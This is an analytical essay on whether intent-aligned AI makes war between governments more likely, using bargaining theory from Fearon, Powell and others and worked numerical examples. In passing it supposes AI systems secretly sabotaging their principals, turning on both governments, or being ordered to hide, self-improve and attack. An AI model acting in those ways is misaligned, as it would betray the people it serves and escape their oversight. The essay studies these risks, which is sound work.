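# Does intent alignment raise the risk of war among human principals?

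## What intent alignment is, and why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person, firm, faction or government that the system serves. Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, because a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its principal does not want, could do enormous harm. But principals also quarrel with one another. Suppose two governments dispute a province, and each has a highly capable AI that does what its government tells it. The AIs plan campaigns, run arms factories, interpret the other side's moves and advise on what to offer in negotiations. Neither AI will turn on the government it serves. Are the two governments now more likely to go to war?

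### Aligned with whom, and with what

The narrow sense of the term comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who began using it in 2017 and published a definition in 2018. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he called an AI intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". This definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An intent-aligned AI can therefore make mistakes, even terrible ones, just as a staff officer can misjudge how much risk a minister will accept while still working for the minister. When an aligned AI is unsure what its principal wants, it should also try to find out, and should weigh whether the matter is important enough to interrupt someone and ask.

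The definition doesn't depend on whether the principal's aims are good. An AI that plans an unprovoked invasion for a government that really wants one is intent-aligned, and it would not be if it secretly sabotaged the invasion. Christiano deliberately left the quality of the principal's aims out of the definition, because he regards getting a powerful AI to work for anyone at all as the more urgent problem and expects it to need quite different techniques from deciding what is worth wanting.

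Other definitions put the line elsewhere. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from DeepMind, set out six things an AI might align with. They come apart quickly once the principal is a government that wants its neighbour's province:

| Target | What the AI does | If the government wants to seize the province |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the principal literally says | Carries out the order as worded, blunders included |
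| Expressed intentions | What the principal means | Plans the seizure the government had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | What the principal's behaviour suggests it prefers | Guesses from how the government acted in past crises |
| Informed preferences | What the principal would want if rational and informed | Advises against a seizure that rests on a mistake, and helps with one that does not |
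| Interests | What is objectively best for the principal | Helps if the country would end up better off |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Depends on whose morality the AI follows |

Christiano's intent alignment is closest to alignment with expressed intentions. It partly covers informed preferences, since an AI that tries to serve its principal well will take into account what the principal would say after some thought.

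Gabriel objected to nearly every row, and several of his objections bear on war. Literal instructions can go wrong, as when an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled forever collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or plainly harmful. Behaviour reveals preferences only for choices people have faced, so it is a poor guide to rare, serious emergencies such as a crisis between armed states. A rational, well-informed principal can still be malicious because, as David Hume argued, reason and full information are compatible with any goal. Aligning an AI with the principal's interests is not enough either, since a theft can be in the thief's interest. Only an AI aligned with values has a built-in limit that a neighbour might count on, though someone still has to choose those values.

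Most of that discussion concerns one person with one AI. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observed that alignment research in general has also tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asked whether developers should consider only the user or also find ways to factor in everybody else. The wider option is societal alignment, in which an AI follows values or rules set by a whole society rather than by one principal. This would not necessarily prevent war, because a society can be one of the two sides, and an AI faithful to a nation's values may well support a war that the nation believes in.

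An obedient AI can also end up in a war that its principal never wanted. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) sort conflicts involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, by whether the principal would have approved of them. A conflict is endorsed if the principal, on reflection, would have approved of it when it deployed the AI, and unendorsed otherwise. If months of the AI's advice unintentionally warp a minister's judgement, the minister might welcome and order a war that would once have seemed mad. That war is still unendorsed, because the minister would not have approved of it when the AI was deployed.

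Clifton and colleagues concede that "on reflection" is vague, but they use it because it separates the problems engineers can fix from those they cannot. Intent alignment removes some causes of unendorsed war, such as an AI that learned to prefer conflict during training. Other causes remain, because a loyal AI can still misjudge how much its principal would give up to avoid a fight. Intent alignment offers no protection against endorsed war, because an AI that fights one is doing what its principal wants.

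### More likely than what?

People who claim or deny that alignment raises the risk of war are comparing a world with alignment to some other world, but they do not always have the same other world in mind. There are four candidates, and one can consistently answer yes for one of them and no for another.

One possible comparison is with a world that has no advanced AI, which means counting all of AI's effects on weapons, industry and the pace of events. Christiano told Filan that, by default, AI systems would come to run most of the militaries that matter, and that changes which once took decades would take a few years or even months. Christiano also noted that attribution is difficult, because a nuclear war in such a world would look from the outside like an AI disaster, but one could equally well count every nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution. Even if war turned out to be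 more likely than in a world without advanced AI, we would learn rather little about alignment from that, since misaligned AI would bring much of the same upheaval.

To isolate the effect of alignment, we have to compare aligned AI with misaligned AI that is equally capable. In the misaligned case, the two governments' AIs would work against them, and the main danger would be that the AIs take power from both. Alignment might therefore raise the risk of war between people and still be much the better outcome. But a government that knows its AI is unreliable may keep it away from the weapons, in which case failing to solve alignment would leave the risk of war roughly unchanged.

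Some critics compare intent alignment with aligning AI to something wider than one principal. In the forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Nay argues that society already has institutions for resolving conflicts with authority, and that AI ought to internalise them. If societally aligned AGI came first, it could make intent-aligned AGI less likely to appear, or limit the damage. Nay thinks work on intent alignment at best diverts effort from societal alignment. Somebody can hold this view and still agree that an obedient AI is far better than a treacherous one.

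The remaining comparison is with the same AI arriving later. A trustworthy AI is easier to put in charge of things, so solving intent alignment early may lead governments to rely on AI for their defence sooner. The value of a delay depends on how fast the transition goes. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. If the transition is that short, a few extra years beforehand could help diplomats a good deal, provided they used them.

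### A deal that both sides prefer

These comparisons require an account of why governments fight. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that the expectation of gain is not enough to explain a war. War destroys things, and both sides know beforehand that it will. If they could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome straight away and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. So even if a government expected to profit from a war, we still need to explain why it did not profit more from a settlement. This way of thinking now dominates the field. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2025) compares the shift to this view to the Copernican Revolution, in form though not in importance.

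Suppose the province is worth 100, each government has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either side. Government A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 40, and Government B will accept any that gives A less than 60, since that leaves B more than 40. Both governments therefore prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. These splits make up the bargaining range.

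Suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability p, and the costs of war are c_A for A and c_B for B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If both sides are risk-neutral, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

The odds of winning determine where the range lies, and the costs of fighting determine how wide it is. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and both sides know it, the range in the example moves from 40–60 to 60–80. Its width is still 20, the sum of the two sides' costs. A stronger A gets more of the province, but neither side has a reason to fight. This is perhaps the least intuitive result in the model, and it matters for AI because it means that the size of an advantage does not by itself cause a war. Fearon measured costs relative to the value of the prize, so a government that cares intensely about the province counts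 as having low costs, even if it expects to lose a great many soldiers.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this. First, there must be a true probability that A would win, and both sides must know that there is one, even if they disagree about what it is. Second, neither leader can prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. Leaders who dislike risk make the range wider. Third, the prize must be divisible, or the parties must have some way to compensate each other.

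Several standard explanations of war seem inadequate because they don't show why two states would fight when a bargain would spare both the losses of war. One is anarchy, the absence of any world authority that could punish an attacker, which writers on international relations often blame for war. Anarchy means that nothing stops a state from using force, but it does not by itself explain why two states would choose force over a bargain.

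### Why they fight anyway

Secrets are one reason rivals fight when a deal would cost less, because they can leave the two sides disagreeing about who is likely to win. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, each values war at 55, and no division of 100 gives 55 to both. A bargaining range exists only if the two estimates sum to less than 1.2.

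Mutual optimism of this kind is a familiar explanation of war, but Fearon considers it incomplete. Rational governments would realise that they cannot both be right, and they could compare what they know, agree on an estimate and settle. Each side's incentive to bluff prevents this. Fearon proved the point for a simple case in which A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and B can first announce how willing it is to fight, with no penalty for lying. Whatever the truth, B does best to make the announcement that leads to the smallest demand. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

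*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) gives an example that can be applied to the province. Government A is either strong, with a three-in-four chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one-in-four chance. B cannot tell which, and thinks the two equally likely. A strong A will fight unless it gets at least 65. A weak A would accept 15, but it can pretend to be strong and demand 65 too. If B always gives A 65, it keeps 35. If B instead refuses to offer more than 15, a weak A accepts and B keeps 85, but a strong A goes to war, which is worth 15 to B. B then gets 50 on average, so it does better by refusing to offer more. This leads to war half the time, even though both sides act rationally and there is a deal both would prefer to war.

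If a strong A could easily prove its strength, the problem would disappear, and Jackson and Morelli interpret public weapons tests and military parades as attempts to do this. But some proofs would weaken the side that gave them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan and would make no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but as Fearon pointed out, it could hardly explain to the Russians how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

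In July 1914 the problem was that German leaders did not believe Russia's warning that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. They had already told one another to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed in such a situation, a government has to do something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but such steps themselves risk war.

Commitment problems are a separate cause of war, and they can produce one even between governments that have no secrets from each other. Both sides would be better off with a deal, but it fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and no one can enforce it. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage, or when one side is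 growing stronger and will be able to demand more later.

It also arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press them for more. Both sides would clearly have liked to avoid the war that followed.

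Jackson and Morelli call commitment problems "probably the single most pervasive reason for bargaining failure". They add that when a war begins over secrets, fighting tends to reveal who is strong, and the parties can then settle if they are able to keep a settlement. A war that begins because nobody can trust a promise may go on until one side wins or the losses become unbearable. Promises between states can hold without a world government if neither side would gain by attacking once the concessions are made, or if a state needs its good name for dealings with others. Paying a threatening neighbour in instalments can also work, as long as the next payment is always worth waiting for.

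A third possible cause of war is a prize that can't be divided. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, the issue that set off the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains much, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. States could even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done over construction contracts. If drawing lots for a throne sounds absurd, the reason usually lies in domestic politics. A lottery with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the losses of fighting, but the loser would have to respect the result, which makes this another commitment problem.

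All of this treats a state as a single actor. Fearon set aside cases where a leader enjoys the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thought such cases very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) analyzes them. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader whose incentives match the country's has a bias of 1.

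Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 50 from the loser. Each country's expected gain is 25 and its expected loss is 35, so a leader with a bias of 1 stays at peace.

A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gain as 50 and wants to fight, but peace is still possible. If the other country's leader is unbiased, that country expects to lose 10 on balance from a war and will pay up to 10 to prevent it. The biased leader also counts payments double and will accept anything above 7.5. With a bias of 3, the smallest acceptable payment rises to about 13.3. That is more than the other country will pay, so the two go to war even though both know everything and could have signed an enforceable treaty.

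Voters are not a reliable check on this. Jackson and Morelli found that a country can gain from having a somewhat hawkish leader, who gets better terms from other countries.

The example also shows that the phrase "a government's AI" is ambiguous. With a bias of 3, the leader wants a war that the country as a whole can expect to be worse off for fighting. An AI aligned with the leader would help start the war, while an AI aligned with the population's interests would advise against it. Intent alignment does not specify whether the leader or the population is the principal.

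Bargaining among more than two parties can fail even if everyone has full information and every treaty is enforceable. Jackson and Morelli imagined three equal countries, any two of which could defeat the third with little loss. Under any division of resources, at least one country has a third or more, and the other two would gain by attacking it together and sharing what it has. They say the theory of war has explored such cases relatively little, which makes it harder to apply to a race among several governments and firms.

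Such a model can't predict much about individual cases. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon granted something similar, since secrets and the absence of a world authority are always present in international politics and war is not. He also admitted that plain error may matter more than secrecy. If leaders reasoned as the model supposes, they would lower their estimate of their own chances whenever an opponent stood firm, and Fearon knew of no clear instance of a leader doing so. The model is better suited to questions about risk, because it can show whether a change makes bargains harder or easier to reach, other things being equal.

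### What AI could change

The *Conflict* section of an online AI safety textbook applies the same causes to disputes among AI agents and between AI agents and people. These causes are shifts in power, private information that its holders have reason to misrepresent, and prizes that can't be divided. When the AIs are obedient and the dispute is still between governments, AI has to act through four factors in their bargaining. In each case, most of the effect comes from how capable the AI is, and alignment determines whether the government can rely on using it.

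- The odds of winning. Better planning, weapons or industry would raise one side's chances. If the change has already happened and everyone can see it, the terms of the deal move and peace can continue. The danger comes from changes that one side expects and cannot prevent, or that reward whoever attacks first.
- The costs of fighting. Machines that replace soldiers would make war cheaper, and perhaps cheapest of all for the leader who orders it.
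- What each side knows. Good analysis could bring two governments to the same estimate of how a war would go, and so remove the honest errors that come from the complexity of the problem. It would do less about deliberate secrecy, and an AI system may be harder to count from outside than tanks or missiles are.
- What each side can promise. AI might watch over a treaty more closely than human inspectors can, or carry out its terms automatically. But an AI that does whatever its government wants will also help that government to break the treaty, and the other government knows this when it decides whether to sign.

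## The general argument that obedient AI makes conflict worse

There is also a more general argument, which skips the details of weapons and bargaining:

1. Principals want incompatible things.
2. Intent-aligned AI gives each of them more power to act on what it wants.
3. That power grows faster than the institutions that settle disputes between them.
4. Conflict therefore becomes likelier, or worse when it happens.

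People who reason this way have different disasters in mind, and war is only one of them.

### Versions of the argument

Nay worries about what happens if intent alignment comes before societal alignment. Obedient AGI would help people build societally aligned AGI only if everyone who had it wanted much the same thing, which Nay considers highly unlikely. The people who had it would also gain a great deal of power, and their lead over everyone else would probably compound. They would then have a strong reason to obstruct any plan to align AI with society as a whole, because they would lose that power. Nay thinks solving intent alignment might even increase existential risk.

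The same premises can support a worry about whoever gives the orders. An AI that does whatever a political leader wants is like an army that puts the leader's wishes above the constitution. If the leader ignores the legal limits on its use, the AI will not resist, and anyone who tries to enforce those limits will have to confront a leader with AGI. Even if the first operators are benevolent, they may change their minds or lose office to somebody worse. The risk from misaligned AI should fall once engineers know how to build aligned AI and do so, but the risk of misuse lasts as long as obedient AGI exists. Spreading AGI among several governments would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the world, but it would also increase the number of pairs of armed rivals, from one with two governments to 45 with ten.

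Another version of the argument depends on how many people command an AGI. The first AGIs will probably take orders, because an obedient AGI seems easier to build than one with good values and because the people who run AI projects like to stay in charge. If nobody uses an early AGI to stop others from building their own, the number of people who command one will keep rising. Eventually one of them may tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing this in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does it is then about 5% a year with five people and about 40% with 50.

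In practice the holders would not act independently, since they would watch and deter one another. Also, if whoever attacks first is likely to win, the first holder of an AGI should have been able to stop others from getting one. If even the first holder couldn't, it isn't clear why a later attacker, facing stronger rivals, would succeed. The best answer is probably that the first holders could have acted but lacked the nerve or did not want to risk a nuclear war.

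In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Critch (2020) scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, got 1 out of 10. In the discussion below the post, Critch argued that increasing everyone's individual agency, by giving people AIs aligned with them, does not automatically make society healthier or more likely to survive. It might just speed up a destructive outcome, as people fight over what an AI is doing or whether it is fair. Critch thought existential failure was more likely to come from such problems than from any other single source, including AIs misaligned with their users or creators.

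Critch argues partly from arithmetic. Suppose a risky event, such as an AI making an important decision or dealing with another AI, happens a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of these events ends in catastrophe, we would have to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. Safety therefore becomes very demanding when powerful agents are everywhere. But the same calculation applies to misaligned AI, and we can't use it to estimate how likely any one of these events is to start a war.

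### Loyal AIs and their principals' quarrels

Principals want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observed that in most real-world dealings the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed. If AIs are sufficiently aligned with their users, we should therefore expect them to show the same mixture of cooperation and competition as human society. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives everyday examples, such as an AI that improves one applicant's CV and may put rival applicants at a disadvantage just by serving its user.

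So far this implies only that conflict will continue, since AIs that exactly reproduced their users' relations would not change the amount of conflict. Hammond and colleagues think conflict could increase. The selfish incentives behind it also give each side a reason to use AI to gain an advantage over the other, and delegating to AI agents could make conflict faster and larger. AI could also remove practical obstacles that keep selfishness in check. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, whereas few people would make that many phone calls themselves. But Hammond and colleagues say only that delegation could make things worse in some circumstances, since AI might also help to resolve conflicts.

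Hammond and colleagues also use the word "conflict" far more broadly than most people do. When the parties' interests partly overlap, they count any outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. That includes lawsuits and overfished lakes as well as wars. They describe a 2024 benchmark in which language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, and sharing a fishery is very different from settling a border dispute. Still, the result suggests that an AI's ability to cooperate is separate from its loyalty.

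Incompatible aims are neither sufficient nor necessary for disaster. In Fearon's model, both governments want the whole province and still prefer a deal to a war. Hammond and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that capable, aligned AIs can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. They add that real zero-sum situations seem fairly rare, while well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts. If that's right, disagreement among principals explains less than the general argument requires, and failure to coordinate explains more.

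### More power on both sides

Giving each side more power does not make war more likely if the power grows equally and nothing else changes. In the earlier example of the province worth 100, each government still has an even chance of winning if AI makes both armies ten times as strong.

However, AI could either raise or lower the losses from fighting. If AI makes war more destructive, so that each side expects to lose 30 instead of 10, the bargaining range widens from 40–60 to 20–80 and a deal should be easier to find. If AI reduces each side's expected loss to 2, the range shrinks to 48–52, and a little overconfidence could then eliminate it. For example, if each government put its own chance of winning at 0.53, each would value war at 51, and no division of 100 gives both that much.

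So AI could make war more destructive without making it more likely. The more destructive a war would be, the harder both sides should try to avoid it. Suppose AI halved the yearly chance of war but made any war ten times as deadly. The expected number of deaths would be five times as high. The general argument is much more convincing about how destructive a war could be than about how likely it is.

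### Whether institutions keep up

The argument depends mostly on the claim that power will outgrow institutions. Critch expected that, once people could align powerful AI with individual users, society would become far more complicated and harder to understand, unless people worked very hard to keep it simple. People would then find it harder to track important international developments or hold the world economy to account. Events would also move too quickly for humans to monitor, so algorithms would have to govern other algorithms. Critch doubted that existing legal norms could keep such a global economy stable.

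Christiano replied in the comments that people already know how to form institutions such as firms and governments, and that these would have AI too. Techniques for aligning an AI with one person can also serve an organisation. AIs that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies and help people negotiate and draft agreements. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI, but he asked Critch what exactly would go wrong once existing institutions had AI and were coordinating most of what AIs did. If the trouble is that people can no longer follow what is happening, an AI that represents their interests well could help them understand it and intervene, and building such an AI is itself an alignment problem.

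Critch was not persuaded. An extremely well aligned AI might work out that its users would be better off if it fitted into society, and change itself accordingly, but Critch preferred to build AIs that fit in from the start. Christiano thought that most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of how large the risks are, and said that an argument about their relative size would be the main thing to change his mind.

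Christiano's reply works best within a single country. A government with courts, police and loyal AI could expose and stop a firm or faction that planned to use its own AI against the state, and would usually have far more resources. Between countries, there is no comparable authority for AI to strengthen, and an AI that makes a foreign ministry more effective strengthens one party to the dispute.

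But the number of governments involved may be small, which makes bargaining easier. If only a handful of powers lead in AI, they can slow down a little without falling behind everyone else. A loyal AI adviser would also tell each leader frankly how likely a war was to kill the leader and everyone else. These points would be less reassuring if AI allowed small states or firms to match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

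### The Hegemon and the Challenger

Even if institutions do fall behind, war does not automatically follow. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an online essay, considers two states, the Hegemon and the Challenger, that are each trying to build an AGI under their full control. It concludes that aligned AGI would not greatly increase the probability of conflict, even while assuming that each state wants as much power relative to the other as it can get.

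The essay starts with reasons to expect more war. AGI is software, so copying it costs almost nothing, which makes attacks cheap. Leaders may also believe that a war begun in cyberspace will stay there and kill few people. An AGI hidden in another country's radar or military communications might be impossible to detect, which would make a non-aggression pact hard to enforce. The outcome then depends on how fast AGI improves and who is ahead.

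| Scenario | Why war might not happen | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AGI improves very fast and the Hegemon is ahead | The Challenger is too weak to strike first and cannot catch up | The Hegemon gains almost unlimited power, and states with such power have rarely been benign |
| AGI improves very fast and the Challenger is ahead | The Hegemon risks nuclear retaliation if it strikes to protect its position | Each side works in secret, so either may misjudge the other |
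| AGI improves slowly and the two are close | A slender lead gives little reason to strike, and AI may come to help defenders more than attackers | Each side wears the other down with many small attacks that are hard to detect |

For the case where AI improves slowly, the essay draws on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that arms races over quality are less likely to lead to war than races over quantity. A breakthrough can change which side is ahead at any moment, so neither side can build a lasting lead, and a race over quality also costs less. The essay expects AI to progress mainly in quality. This is debatable, because a state with more computing power can run more copies of the same AI.

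It also cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that drone swarms and cyberattacks might favour attackers at first, but would favour defenders once both sides had built up enough to find and plug the gaps. They warned that people have misjudged such things in the past. Before the First World War, many assumed that attackers had the advantage, when in fact defenders did.

One commenter thought the essay had misidentified the rivals. They would be teams of engineers at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them friends, and neither team would want to bomb the other. The author replied that a successful team would start to accumulate resources and attract attention. Either the government would take it over or it would become something like a government itself, and other states would treat it as one.

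The essay's conclusion is more reassuring than its scenarios justify. It relies on nuclear weapons to restrain a Hegemon that is falling behind, but treats a Challenger in the same position as helpless. A Challenger with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before the Hegemon's lead became permanent. The essay also accepts that secrecy and unenforceable agreements could make war more likely if AGI improves slowly. Its scenarios fit better with the view that AGI could either raise or lower the risk of war.

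### How much of this is due to alignment?

Most of what has gone wrong in these scenarios would go wrong with any sufficiently powerful tool. Tanks and steel mills have no aims of their own, but they too gave rival governments more power to pursue incompatible goals. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* makes a similar argument from capability, which does not depend on whom the AI obeys. Rapid progress in AI could disrupt the present equilibrium, and as a very rough estimate, it is as likely to multiply the risk of war by ten as to divide it by ten. This raises the expected risk. If the risk were 1% a year, it would become either 10% or 0.1%, which average about 5%.

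The claim that AI gives each principal more power still depends on alignment, because a brilliant AI military planner that secretly works against its government does not make that government stronger.

But rival governments respond to what they believe about an AI, and they may be wrong. If both governments mistakenly think that their AIs are loyal, they will arm, threaten and bargain much as they would if it were true, until the AIs turn on them. A commenter on *AI and the Probability of Conflict* thought this was realistic, arguing that a plausible aligned AGI would stay aligned only up to a certain level of power. Its operators might know that running it harder increased the risk of destroying the world, and still accept, say, another 5% risk because a rival might get there first. The author conceded that the essay had drawn too sharp a line between aligned and unaligned AGI. In this scenario,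 rivalry between governments leads to a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, possibly without the governments ever fighting each other.

Critch proposed that alignment adds to the danger more directly, because people deploy AI sooner when they can rely on it. Progress in alignment would then leave society less time to negotiate international treaties on the use of AI. The argument depends on Critch's assumption that developers release a system roughly when its reliability reaches some fixed level. If so, better research leads to an earlier release but not to a system that is more reliable when released.

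Christiano objected that developers probably weigh several qualities at once. If they release a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total, for instance, better research would make the released system more reliable and somewhat slower. His objection was about research on robustness, which aims to keep AI working in unfamiliar conditions, but Critch had made much the same claim about alignment. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

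Suppose a system scores 6 for reliability and 4 for speed, and both scores rise by 1 a year. Researchers then find a way to add 2 points of reliability immediately. The last row of the table adds a case neither of them discussed, in which a rival's progress determines the date.

| When developers release the system | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 9 (Critch) | After 3 years, with reliability 9 | After 1 year, with reliability 9 |
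| When reliability and speed total 16 (Christiano) | After 3 years, with reliability 9 | After 2 years, with reliability 10 |
| After 3 years, because a rival will | With reliability 9 | With reliability 11 |

Christiano's rule still brings the release forward by a year, so some of Critch's concern about treaties still applies, but governments also get an AI that is less likely to misunderstand them in a crisis. When a rival sets the release date, the research does not bring it forward at all. Critch's link is therefore strongest when governments would wait for an AI they could trust, and weakest in an all-out arms race, when they would deploy whatever they had.

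## Shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

A rival's progress in AI can tempt a government to attack, as well as hurry it into deploying its own AI. If one side expects AI to make the other much stronger, it may start a preventive war while it still has a fair chance of winning. Fearon had already counted a rival's growing power among the commitment problems that can cause war. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the danger lies in shifts of power that are both large and fast. Such shifts can lead to war even when both governments know exactly what their odds of winning are today and what they will be next year.

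### When no payment is large enough

Suppose the disputed province yields 1 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the remaining years. One government, the rising side, is about to finish a powerful military AI. The two sides would have even chances in a war this year, but from next year the rising side would win with probability 0.9. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.5 whenever it happens.

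If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.1 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to it, so the rising side need not offer it more than 0.4 for the last nine years. Even if the rising side gives up the whole of this year's yield to prevent war, the declining side gets only 1.4 by waiting, so it attacks. It would attack even if it negotiated so well next year that it captured everything the two sides saved by not fighting, because waiting would then bring it only 2.4.

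Neither side wants this outcome. A war now is worth 4.5 to the rising side too, and an even split of the province for ten years would give each side 5. The rising side would promise such a split, but for most of those years it will be strong enough to take more, and nobody can enforce the promise.

More generally, war breaks out when the value of fighting for the declining side falls from one year to the next by more than the rising side can concede in the meantime. In the example, that value falls by 4.1, and the rising side can concede only 1.

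Whether the declining side prefers war depends on how long the advantage lasts. If the province yields for only two years, fighting now brings the declining side 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rising side can offer more than that by giving up the first year's yield, even if it takes everything in the second, so peace holds. With three years of yield, the declining side is indifferent between war and peace, and with more than three it prefers war.

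The risk of war also depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose the total shift is as large as before, but the rising side's odds climb by 0.05 a year and reach 0.9 only in the ninth year. In the second year, a war would be worth 0.45 × 9 − 0.5 = 3.55 to the declining side, 0.95 less than in the first. The rising side can make up the difference by giving away nearly all of the first year's yield, and the transfers it needs to make after that are smaller, so there is no war.

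An attack can be worthwhile for the declining side even if the AI will probably not work. If the project either succeeds by next year or never does, a 14% chance of success is enough. The declining side would prefer to wait if war were costly enough. In the original example, war would have to cost each side more than 4, or 40% of everything the province will ever yield.

A new alliance or an oil field could shift power in the same way, but AI might bring a shift that is large, fast and lasting. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: attacks that no other state can stop, defences that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence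 Race and International Security*). A state with all four would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

### What obedience adds

In the example, the AI reliably served the rising side. Suppose instead that it might turn on both governments and take the province for itself. The declining side still loses by waiting, since either its rival or the AI will take what it has. But the rising side now has something to lose too.

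The rising side can expect about 8.6 over the last nine years if it keeps developing the AI and the AI obeys. If both sides stop developing such AI, the odds stay even and each can expect about 4.5. If the rising side lost only the province in an AI takeover, it would prefer the halt once the chance of takeover passed 48%. It would presumably lose far more than that, and if we count the loss as 50, the threshold drops to 7%. When engineers solve intent alignment, the chance of takeover falls towards zero, so the rising side no longer wants a halt, though the declining side wants one as much as before.

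The rising side might still stop for fear of an attack, since a war now would leave it with 4.5 and a halt with an even split would give it 5. But a government that halts only to avoid an attack has a strong reason to resume work in secret, and less reason to do so if it also fears its own AI. Alignment reduces that fear, so it makes a halt harder to trust even where both sides would agree to one.

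In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. The case rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. A rival that makes the same assumptions has to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might launch a limited strike to stop the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman also thought a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and undermine liberal democracy.

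Reliable obedience would remove only the second of these dangers, the loss of control. It could well make a strike more likely, because an AI that does what Washington wants is a more useful weapon.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives exact conditions for when countries will race. In this RAND model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a steady pace and an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff of B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

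A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The outcome depends on whether this gain is larger than c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows the resulting payoffs for a high and a low shared cost.

| What the countries do | If the shared cost is 25 | If the shared cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a steady pace | 60 each | 60 each |
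| One accelerates alone | 51 for that country, 19 for the other | 66 for that country, 34 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 35 each | 50 each |

When the cost is 25, neither country gains by accelerating if the other keeps a steady pace. They can still get stuck in a race, because a country that stays steady while its rival accelerates gets 19, when it would get 35 by accelerating too. This is a coordination game, in which each country will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, though each would get 60 if both stayed steady. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone is not enough to prevent a race.

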